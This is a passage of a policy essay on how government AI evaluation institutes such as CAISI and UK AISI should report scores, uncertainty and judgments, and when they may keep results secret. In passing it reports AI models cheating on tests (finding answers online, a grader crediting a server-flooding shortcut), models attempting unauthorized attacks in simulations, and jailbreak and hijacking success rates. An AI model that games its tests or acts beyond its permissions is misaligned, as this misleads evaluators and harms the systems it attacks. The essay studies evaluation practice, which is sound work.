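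In the short run, the best protection against a small fraud is the number of people who would have to keep quiet about it. The national total has to match the industry figures, which different staff work on and investors study closely. The American Prospect expects direct interference to set off resignations and leaks. This seems likely, but it depends on experienced staff who know what the figures should look like, and the bureau has been losing them. A long, consistent series also helps. The unemployment rate goes back to 1948, so an abrupt and convenient break would need explaining.

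### Do the rules fail when they are most needed?

A skeptic could say that these rules work only under governments that wouldn't interfere anyway. Moreno replaced the people who would not cooperate. The code at Greece's agency gave its head sole authority, and a court punished him for using that authority. Trump broke the rule on early release and kept his early access. On this view, the American jobs figures have stayed free of manipulation only because nobody powerful has seriously tried to change them yet.

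No rule can stop a determined government from taking over an agency, but rules affect what the government has to do to get the number it wants, and how many people see it doing so. In August 2025 Trump had no quiet way to alter the July figure, because he received it the evening before its fixed release date, when the bureau had already finished the report. Instead, he publicly attacked the figure and fired the commissioner. The Senate then had to confirm her replacement, and his first choice failed.

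Argentina also shows that exposing a fraud does not necessarily end it. Outsiders proved the fraud early, but it continued until voters chose another government. Exposure still had some value because workers, investors and the IMF could stop relying on the false index. People who could not avoid the index, such as bondholders whose payments were tied to it by contract, kept losing money.

The American jobs figures may have survived because powerful investors rely on them. Mike Konczal, a former White House economist under President Biden, told The American Prospect that "hedge funds would call the White House" if anyone disrupted or politicized BLS data. Other federal statistics lack such influential users, and the Trump administration has ended some of them, including the Agriculture Department's annual report on hunger and a system that tracked drug-related visits to emergency rooms. The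 rules on release dates, early access and methods govern how an agency publishes a figure, but they gave the people who relied on those programs no way to keep them going.

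## Which of these rules fit the results of a model evaluation?

The rules of statistical agencies suit the scores in a model evaluation, and the standards for intelligence analysis suit the judgments an institute draws from those scores. An AI institute needs both, because most of its reports mix scores with judgments. In May 2026, for example, CAISI reported that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI had measured the scores carefully, but its eight-month estimate depended heavily on which tests it counted.

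### Scores, judgments and the rules for each

If an institute gives a model 100 laboratory problems and the model solves 62, another evaluator using the same model, problems and settings should get roughly the same score. An official could still distort the score, but mostly in ways that statistical agencies already guard against, such as changing the method after seeing the result or delaying publication until after an election.

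The claim "This model could help a novice make a dangerous virus" is harder to check than a score of 62. To infer it from the score, someone has to assume that written problems resemble laboratory work, that a novice would recognize a wrong answer, and that the model's safeguards would fail. Honest experts could disagree about each assumption, and no margin of error accounts for them. Readers need to know how likely the institute thinks the harm is, how good its evidence is, and which assumptions matter most, all of which ICD 203 requires intelligence analysts to explain.

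A national "lead" depends on someone's choices about which models represent each country, which skills count, and how much weight each skill gets, although it looks like a measurement because it comes as a number.

No published proposal seems to apply ICD 203 as a whole to an AI institute, so the mapping below is new and untried.

| Part of a report | Example | Rules that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Score | "The model solved 62 of 100 tasks" | Statistical: a method fixed in advance, a margin of error, labeled revisions |
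| Comparison of scores | "Model B solved 8 more tasks than Model A" | Statistical, plus equal effort on both models and a stated reason for comparing these two |
| Judgment about danger | "The model could help a novice make a virus" | ICD 203: likelihood, confidence, assumptions, alternatives |
| National lead | "Chinese models are eight months behind" | ICD 203, with the calculation published under the statistical rules |
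| Policy | "Companies should avoid this model" | Neither; a minister should say it separately, under the minister's own name |

Under ICD 203, an institute might write: "This model is likely to help a biology student plan the procedure. We have low confidence in this judgment because we had the model for only four days and never received the version without safeguards." The institute should also say what evidence would change its judgment, such as results from a trial with volunteers in a real laboratory.

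The vocabulary needs some adapting. Intelligence analysts mostly use "likely" for events that will either happen or not. In the example, "likely" could mean that the model probably has the ability, or that it would help most students but not all of them. An institute should say which meaning it intends.

CAISI already uses probability words without defining them. In July 2026 it wrote that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) at its release. On ODNI's scale, "probably" means a 55 to 80 percent chance. CAISI may have meant that, or it may have been nearly certain and worded the claim cautiously.

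### What do 62 and 70 out of 100 show?

Suppose that Model A solves 62 of 100 tasks and Model B solves 70 of another 100 from the same large pool. Model B looks better, but it may just have drawn easier tasks or had some luck. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance, is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 100 + 0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.067, or 6.7 points.

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured gap of 8 points, from about −5 to 21. The data are compatible with Model B being much better or slightly worse. With 1,000 tasks for each model and the same percentages, the interval narrows to about 4 to 12 points.

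A minister will probably want to know how likely it is that Model B is better. If the evaluators start with no opinion about the gap (a flat prior) and treat the uncertainty as a bell curve, the probability is about 88 percent with 100 tasks each and above 99.9 percent with 1,000 tasks each. ICD 203's term for the first figure is "very likely." The second is above the top of the directive's scale.

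After the smaller test, an evaluator could therefore write either that Model B is very likely better or that the difference is not statistically significant. Both statements are accurate, so the institute should choose its wording before the test and always report the gap and the interval.

The evaluators could also learn more from 100 tasks by giving both models the same ones. Suppose both models solve 59 of them, Model B alone solves 11, Model A alone solves 3, and neither solves 27. The totals are still 62 and 70, but the models differ on only 14 tasks, and Model B wins most of those. The interval shrinks to about 1 to 15 points, and the probability that Model B is better rises above 98 percent, or "almost certain." Readers can't work this out from the totals alone, which is a good reason to publish results task by task when the tasks themselves aren't dangerous.

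### Picking the best of five runs

Most AI models give different answers when rerun, so an evaluator can raise a score without falsifying anything. Suppose an evaluator who wants Model A to look better runs it five times, on 100 fresh tasks each time, and reports only the best run. If the model's true success rate is 62 percent, the standard deviation of a single score is about 4.9 points. The best of five independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so reporting only the best run adds about 5.6 points on average.

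Model A's expected score rises to nearly 68, and the 8-point gap with Model B shrinks to about 2.4. If the evaluators then repeated the earlier calculation without mentioning the other four runs, the probability that Model B was better would fall from 88 to about 64 percent. The report's wording would change from "very likely" to "likely," even though every number in it came from a real test.

The gain is usually smaller when an evaluator reruns the same tasks. If Model A always solves 52 of them, never solves 28, and solves each of the other 20 half the time, its average is still 62, but the best of five runs scores only about 2.6 points higher. Choosing the best of five prompts could add more, because some prompts really are better than others.

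Evaluators need to search for good prompts and strong attacks, because a real attacker would, but they should search on separate practice tasks. CAISI did this when it tested whether attackers could hijack an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools. It chose the best of 31 public attacks for each model on a development set, then measured how often that attack worked on a separate test set. In another test, CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks on 30 malicious requests, and its description of that test does not mention a separate set.

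### What the institutes' own guidance covers

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two things an accuracy score can mean. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions.

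If Model A took the same 100 tasks thousands of times, the evaluators would know its benchmark accuracy almost exactly, but they would still be unsure of its generalized accuracy because the tasks might be unusually easy. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the publication, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. A finding about danger nearly always depends on generalized accuracy, since attackers will not limit themselves to the tasks in the test.

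Keller and colleagues recommend generalized linear mixed models as one way to estimate an AI model's accuracy on the larger pool of questions that a test is meant to sample. This method treats the chance of a correct answer as depending on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty. In an analysis of 22 AI models on three tests, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, though it needs more assumptions. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. In an example from NIST, a group of AI models averaged roughly 83 percent on two sets of tasks, one on reading tables and one on logical fallacies, but answered each table question more consistently than each logic question. When a score varies more from run to run, it is easier for someone to pick a run with the result they want.

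A companion draft, AI 800-2, sets out voluntary practices for the whole process in three stages. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists these as defining objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

The institutes' international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, completed its first guidance document in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document's four subjects: objectives and choice of tests, comparability, elicitation, and the running and logging of tests. The comparability advice covers the settings used to produce answers and the criteria used to score them. In a separate post, France's institute advised evaluators short of time or money to first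 identify the decision their work will inform and which results would change it, and to begin with light tests that show whether deeper ones are worthwhile.

The French advice resembles ICD 203's standard on relevance to the customer. The rest of the guidance is mostly about scores. The network's four subjects don't include how to word a judgment about danger or what evaluators should do if an official wants the wording changed.

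### The September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* lists public tests of software engineering, general knowledge, mathematics and resistance to hijacking, and tests CAISI built, including one for Chinese Communist Party censorship.

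NIST's press release *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions in a simulated environment. With a common jailbreak, that DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

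The second paragraph of the release was a statement from Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who said that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted." But the report itself, according to MeriTalk, disclaimed any endorsement or general claim of superiority and acknowledged "methodological limitations." A statistical agency would have had to leave Lutnick's remarks out of its release, because Directive No. 4 requires policy-neutral press releases. He could have published them separately, so that readers could tell the center's findings from his opinion of them.

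The scores were also less one-sided than Lutnick's statement. In December, CAISI published a table with results for most of the same models, including these.

| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
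| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 |

GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight tests, by more than 30 points on Cybench but by less than one on MMLU-Pro. V3.1 beat Opus 4 on both mathematics tests and narrowly on GPQA. It also beat gpt-oss, the only American model tested that has downloadable weights, on six of the eight. A business that wanted to run a model on its own computers would have cared most about that comparison. Tom's Hardware nevertheless reported that OpenAI and Anthropic outperformed DeepSeek in all tests.

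Ratios can also make a gap sound larger. Opus 4 scored 12 points more than V3.1 on SWE-Bench Verified, which means it solved 22 percent more tasks. According to the release, DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives the rates as 5 percent in English and 12 percent in Chinese for V3.1, and 2 to 3 percent for the American models. Both the ratio and the percentages are correct, but the percentages would be more useful to a reader who doesn't use the model in Chinese.

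### What critics said, and what CAISI changed

*The Demonization of DeepSeek* (Hartford, 2025) called the evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science." Hartford makes AI models with their restrictions removed and favors open models, so he had an interest in the dispute. His main complaints were that outsiders could not reproduce the private tests, that CAISI had not tested American models for American bias, and that it had confused the risks of sending data to DeepSeek's servers with those of running DeepSeek's models at home.

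The complaint about private tests has some merit. He was also right that a test for only one country's propaganda cannot show which country's models are more biased. But he was wrong that CAISI had compared DeepSeek with no other open models, since it included gpt-oss. He also objected that the report contained no evidence of backdoors or stolen data, but CAISI did not claim either in the release's findings. Those findings describe what the models did when attackers tried to misuse them, which matters wherever the models run.

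CAISI does not seem to have answered Hartford publicly, but its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on 1 May 2026, was less open to some of these criticisms. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, explained how it had calculated the overall result, and published the release without a minister's statement. It compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Opus 4.6 on nine benchmarks.

CAISI also published a result favorable to DeepSeek. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. CAISI said it had excluded American models that performed significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token (the unit of text that companies bill for), which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That rule is reasonable, and because CAISI stated it, critics can try a different one. The result is also evidence against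 the suspicion that CAISI publishes only what the government would like to hear about Chinese models.

### Where the eight months came from

CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, to combine its scores. The method treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that a model solves a task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. CAISI fitted the abilities and difficulties to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then converted the abilities to a scale like the Elo ratings in chess.

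GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on this scale and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each with a margin of error of 28 points. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be roughly as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. It gave no margin of error for the eight months, and its table of scores does not include GPT-5.

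A rough calculation suggests that sampling error was a small part of the uncertainty. If GPT-5 also scored about 800, the best American models gained 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. V4 Pro's margin of 28 points would then equal only about two weeks of progress at that rate.

The choice of tests mattered much more. On the tests that DeepSeek reported, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old. DeepSeek had an incentive to choose flattering tests, but some of CAISI's own results also point to a short lag. V4 Pro roughly matched Opus 4.6 on science and mathematics, but trailed by 14 points on a cyber test, 16 on CAISI's private software test (PortBench), and 17 on abstract reasoning. The overall estimate of the lag weighted five subjects equally, so different weights could have noticeably changed the result.

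*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rates AI models on four skills instead of the single scale used in a similar ranking, because some tests that are trivial for humans are hard for models. The same argument applies to national leads, since a country can be two months behind in one skill and a year behind in another. The average of those gaps may not be useful to anyone who has to make a decision.

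Committing to the tests in advance stopped CAISI from dropping one after seeing V4 Pro's result, but it could not stop someone from choosing subjects in which American models were already known to be strong. CAISI could have addressed both problems by publishing the lag for each subject and showing how the total changed when it left one out. It did part of this in its July report on GLM-5.2, where it compared the model's overall ability with that of a model released in December 2025 and its cyber ability with that of one released in February 2026. Those dates imply lags of about six and four months.

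An estimated eight-month lag at one date does not show that the gap is growing, and CAISI described a lead that "tends" to be about that long. Some readers made the stronger claim. For example, The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that Chinese models were losing ground.

### Grading the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation

The table below grades CAISI's May 2026 evaluation against the nine tradecraft standards in ICD 203. The directive does not bind CAISI, and CAISI's staff had no reason to write the evaluation to meet those standards.

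| Standard | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and methods | Mostly met | It lists tests, settings and computing budgets, but describes PortBench only briefly and estimates V4 Pro's cyber score from part of the test |
| Uncertainty | Partly met | The overall scores have margins of error; the individual scores and the eight months do not |
| Information, assumptions and judgments | Partly met | The appendix states the equal weights, but the findings present the lag as if it were a measurement |
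| Alternatives | Partly met | It reports DeepSeek's rival estimate, but does not examine why the two sets of tests disagree |
| Relevance and implications | Partly met | Buyers learn about costs; nobody learns what the lag means for security |
| Clear argument | Met | The main judgment comes first |
| Change from earlier judgments | Not met | DeepSeek had gone from costing more than a comparable American model to usually costing less, and the page does not mention it |
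| Accuracy | Too early to grade | The claims are specific enough to check, but outsiders cannot run PortBench |
| Visual information | Met | Charts show the trend and the two competing sets of results |

These are one reader's grades, and people who apply the standards independently often disagree. The missing comparison with September is the clearest fault and would have been the easiest to fix. It would have taken one sentence to say that the cost finding had changed and whether the cause was better DeepSeek models, different prices or a different American model in the comparison.

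The July report on GLM-5.2 would score higher on uncertainty and on separating information from judgment. For each subject, CAISI put its overall assessment, its test results and the developer's claims in separate boxes. It also gave standard errors for individual tests, including V4 Pro's, so readers could now judge how firm some of the May comparisons were. If the scores are treated as independent, GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 34 points on PortBench, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 22 to 46. On FrontierScience, a test of scientific reasoning, it led by 5.5 points with an interval of −3 to 14, so that test alone could not show which model was better.

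### Where the rules fit badly

AI evaluators have no equivalent of the long unemployment series, because tests become too easy for new models within a few years or even months. In CAISI's May evaluation, all four models scored between 90 and 100 percent on all three mathematics tests, which left little room to show a difference between them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many tasks in biology tests no longer provide useful information, though the difficult ones still distinguish between models.

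An institute therefore has to replace its tests, and each time it could choose a more convenient one. CAISI's July report has no abstract reasoning test, although V4 Pro's weakness in that area contributed to the eight-month estimate in May. It also adds a cyber test called ExploitBench. The report does not point out or explain these changes. CAISI did better in December 2025, when it warned that its censorship scores for another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, were not comparable with September's because it had added questions.

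Statistical agencies give three reports' notice of a new method, which would be too slow for AI. A workable version would require an institute to announce a new test before using it in a finding, and to run the old and new tests side by side on several models. Item response theory helps because it can link tests given to different models, as long as some models have been given both.

Models can also pass tests by cheating. In November 2025, CAISI described searching its own records for examples. GPT-5 had found answers to Cybench's hacking challenges on the internet in three cases. In another test, GPT-4o was supposed to disable a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with random data instead, and the automatic grader gave it credit. Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of the tests, but CAISI warned that its search could have missed some.

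When evaluators discover that a model cheated, they should correct the score, label the correction and keep the old figure available, as in an ordinary statistical revision. They should also check every model they compared, since correcting only the foreign or only the domestic ones would bias the result. In its December table, CAISI gives GPT-5's Cybench score as 73.5 without saying whether that score still counts the answers found online.

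Private tests are less likely to leak, and NIST is making more use of them. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a program that will grade models on exclusive data, and NIST describes a "sequestered testbed" for researchers. A second institute could check such a test if it signed a confidentiality agreement.

Other institutes can already run their own tests on open-weight models. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October 2026 which found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable of writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Independent comparison of this kind exposed Argentina's false inflation rate. But it works best for models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, so a distorted finding about DeepSeek would be easier to catch than one about an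 unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

Announcing release dates in advance is another poor fit. A statistical agency can publish its dates a year ahead, but an AI institute does not know when a company will launch its next model. It could instead promise to publish within a fixed period after launch. CAISI published its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking 36 days after the model came out, and NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment after 31 days, so both would have met a 45-day limit. An institute that missed the deadline would have to say so and explain why, which would make a politically convenient delay visible. The period would have to start at the public launch, since an earlier date could reveal a company's plans.

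Finally, a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, and neither a larger sample nor more careful wording would correct for that.

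## When may an evaluator keep its results secret?

An evaluator has good reasons to hide the questions in a private test or the wording of an attack that still works, but it seldom needs to hide that it tested a model or roughly what it found. The US government now tests AI models' cyber capabilities under a classified process. Its civilian evaluation center has published six reports on Chinese models since the start of 2025 and none with an American model as its subject.

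### What secrecy protects

Publishing some details of an evaluation would help attackers. CAISI tests models' safeguards with 30 malicious cyber requests. It keeps the requests private but reports how often each model complied, so readers learn how well the safeguards hold. Describing the flaws that UK AISI found in GPT-5 would have been dangerous before OpenAI fixed them, but much less so afterward.

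With an open-weight model, early warning is more useful than waiting for a fix, because nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded. UK AISI and CAISI published their joint results on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 23 July 2026, four days before the deadline Moonshot had set for releasing the weights. Japan's AI Safety Institute suggests that companies use such results to decide which software flaws to fix first, although it has not tested whether this improves their decisions.

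Company secrets about a model mostly lose their value when it launches. Rivals and investors could learn from a leaked score how strong an unreleased model is, but once the model is on sale, anyone can measure it. Details of how a safeguard works may need protection for longer.

Publication can also spoil a test, because developers may train their models on the questions. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public software test, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0. On PortBench, which CAISI keeps private, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. GLM-5.2's training data may have included some of the public problems, or the two tests may measure different skills. Either way, CAISI can protect PortBench by hiding its questions and still publish the scores.

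### What secrecy can hide

Japan's institute made a serious mistake in October 2026 and caught it partly because other people's results were public. It tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The model averaged 0.61 points out of 16, well below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The low score was surprising because others had already reported that GLM-5.3 was good at writing attack code.

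The evaluators checked the logs and found that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never called the tool that grades the code, so it could not have scored on them. They changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning and ran both models again. GLM-5.3 then averaged 8.34 and GLM-5.2 averaged 3.37, according to 日本時事新聞. The error would have been harder to catch if the wrong score had matched everyone's expectations. If every evaluator had worked in secret, ministers might have received the 0.61 score as good news.

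The table gives ExploitBench scores as percentages of the maximum.

| Model | Japan's institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 17.5, then 21.0 after the correction | 21.4 in one July report, 24 in another |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.8, then 52.1 after the correction | About 61, counting the best of three tries |
| Opus 4.8 | 32.6 | 38.1 |

Japan's corrected figure for GLM-5.2 nearly matches CAISI's first one, which makes both more credible. Their figures for Opus 4.8 differ, perhaps because CAISI had a version with some safeguards switched off. CAISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 appeared six days apart, and the later report does not explain the change. Outsiders can ask about the change only because CAISI published both figures.

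Secrecy can also hide an evaluator's own failures. UK AISI could have kept quiet about the models' unauthorized actions during its cyber tests, but it disclosed them on 4 August and changed its procedures, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). It later published an account of its security changes and the remaining work.

### Testing under the June 2026 order

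President Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of the classified cyber tests. They must consult several other officials, including the Commerce Secretary through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI.

The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development is a "covered frontier model," meaning one whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold. The NSA's director decides after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, under terms that protect its secrets. The developer and the government choose those partners together. This part of the order does not authorize a compulsory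 license.

Under the order, developers and researchers may receive the assessments "as appropriate," but it is not entirely clear who decides what is appropriate. The order's next sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director. Senator Ted Budd took that to include the sharing of results, but it may refer only to which models are covered. The order does not provide for giving results to the public or to Congress.

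The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a means of attack. Officials who think of a model as an asset may want to hide its strengths as well as its weaknesses. But the classified process covers only cyber capabilities, and the order does not require anyone to stop publishing. The reported halt to all of CAISI's public assessments therefore went further than the order required.

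The administration had finished the framework by 3 August. An official confirmed that the White House would discuss it with industry the next day but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not disclosed the testing metrics or a start date. The framework was still not public on 10 September, according to CBS News.

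There may be good reasons to classify the tests, but it is hard to see why the whole framework should be secret. An attacker gains little from knowing how long the government may keep a model or whether a company can comment on a draft. Outsiders need to know both to judge whether the government treats companies alike. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) thinks few people would object to the order's individual cybersecurity measures, but criticizes its lack of transparency and accountability.

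### Budd's letter and what CAISI published next

On 26 June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House and others, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries and the NSA's director, asking that CAISI be allowed to resume publishing its research. He relied on a newspaper story for the claim that publication had stopped. Budd argued that open findings help outside researchers and that CAISI and the NSA could work together. His letter included the phrase "to the extent possible", which left room for some secrecy. The title of his office's press release, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), omits that qualification.

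CAISI published again three weeks after the letter. No public evidence shows that the letter was the reason.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | General and cyber capabilities, safeguards, resistance to hijacking |
| 23 July, updated 12 August | Joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI | Preliminary cyber results |
| 17 September | Assessment of GLM-5.3 | Cyber capabilities; CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model |
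| 24 November | Draft on measuring "uplift," the improvement AI makes to people's performance | Methods |

The September date comes from an Anthropic analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The November date comes from NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST also lists a guide to handling incidents during training and testing. In October, the company Scale published a chemistry benchmark made in partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

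The Associated Press therefore overstated the halt when it reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center released its next assessment 38 days after the Wall Street Journal reported the halt. All three assessments since the order are of Chinese models, but this pattern began before the order. The American institute's last public report on an American model was its joint evaluation with Britain of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, a month before Trump took office. It then published evaluations of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026.

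Some findings about American models did reach the public in other ways. CAISI described how GPT-5 had cheated on a test, and OpenAI wrote about security flaws found through its work with NIST, as CyberScoop reported.

Part of the pattern has an innocent explanation. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model without anyone's permission, but it tests unreleased American models under agreements that protect the companies' secrets. Those agreements would not explain why it has published no report on American models that are already public. CAISI was able to publish scores for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in the GLM-5.2 report, but it has not published its own finding about what those scores mean for safety.

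### How accurate reports can mislead

Suppose an institute tests ten American and ten Chinese models and finds a serious flaw in four of each. If it publishes only the Chinese results, readers will see four seriously flawed Chinese models and no American ones. Every report could be accurate, yet together they would suggest a difference that does not exist. Readers who knew about the ten unpublished tests could at least reserve judgment.

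Using American models only for comparison also changes how people read the scores. In the GLM-5.2 report, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, which looks like an American lead. In a report on Mythos Preview, readers would take the same 57.2 as a warning about how well the model can build attacks.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a similar case. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts, and the institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended businesses on its own. The most capable closed models had completed the same attack in six and seven of ten attempts, but the assessment draws no conclusion about the danger from those models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the assessment as evidence that America leads in AI.

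The evaluators had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which the public versions keep, so the higher scores do not show that the public versions are more dangerous. Whether they are depends on how well the safeguards work. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests but never succeeded against safeguarded Claude models. The result may well be right, but it comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.3. CAISI has compared some American safeguards with Chinese ones, but a full public report on Claude would be a better check on Anthropic's claim.

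### What Britain publishes

UK AISI publishes unwelcome results about named American models. It published its evaluation of Mythos Preview within a week of getting access, according to CEPA. In September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. In July it estimated that open-weight models trailed closed ones in cyber capabilities by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

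Other results appear only in the companies' own reports, where the companies have a say in what to include. Still others are published late and in bulk. The institute's first Frontier AI Trends Report brought together two years of tests, according to the *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). The report helps readers see where the technology is heading, but it comes too late for someone deciding whether to use a model tested two years earlier.

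The British record has gaps too. The institute has tested more than 30 models, but the titles and summaries in AISI's list of posts name only about a dozen. None of these is a Google model, although Google DeepMind is based in London and gives the institute access to its models. This is weak evidence of a deliberate omission, since Google's models may be among those in the group comparisons. But Google DeepMind is the closest Britain has to a national champion in AI, and outsiders can't tell whether the omission is accidental.

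### Can an institute publish part of a result?

A public register would let readers see, with little extra work for the institute, when it had published only some of its results. The institute would add an entry whenever it began a test, using a code name if the model was unreleased, and later fill in the model's name, the method and a grade. An entry might read: "Model 27, tested 3 to 21 March. Cyber: 3 out of 4. Biology: withheld until 1 June." If the register listed 12 tests and the institute had published five reports, readers could see which seven were missing. They could not do this when CAISI announced in May that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, because it gave only the total and no list.

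The institute would have to define its grades before testing, or an official could move a threshold to turn a 3 into a 2. Even then, a grade leaves out a lot, including whether the evaluators had enough time. Attackers may also use the grades to choose which model to try. That risk is small for a closed model with good safeguards, and attackers can test an open-weight model themselves.

Delayed release works best if each secret has its own expiry date. The institute could withhold attack details until the company fixes the flaw, company information until launch, and test questions until it retires the test. It should be able to publish scores before it releases the questions. When a period ends, the institute should publish automatically unless a named official signs an extension and gives a reason. Attack details should also have a final deadline, because otherwise a company could keep a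 finding secret by never fixing the flaw.

Even a short delay gives people time to change a report. CAISI (2026) completed its GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, and someone apparently updated Z.ai's market value in between. That edit was harmless, but a log of changes would let an auditor confirm that nobody had changed the findings.

Legislators with security clearance could receive the full version of a classified result and compare it with the public summary. For this to be useful, they would need the right to announce that a summary was misleading, even if they could not explain why. Both parties should receive the full version at the same time, since either might quote it selectively. Few legislators could judge how prompts were chosen or answers were graded, so they would also need technical staff who had not worked on the evaluation.

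An allied institute can check a result by repeating the test. Japan's work on GLM-5.3 is a better example of this than the joint assessment of Kimi K3, because two institutes that work together may share the same mistakes. Closed models are harder to check this way. Britain, for example, did not get early access to Mythos 5.1. Even so, UK AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both American models, gave Americans public findings that their own center had not provided.

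CEPA reports that governments do not want to depend on classified American assessments. The United States could share a classified test with a close intelligence partner such as Britain, which could run it separately and announce only whether it had reached the same grade. But Britain relies on American intelligence and on American companies' models, so it may be reluctant to announce that its grade differed.

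## What legal position would protect an evaluator?

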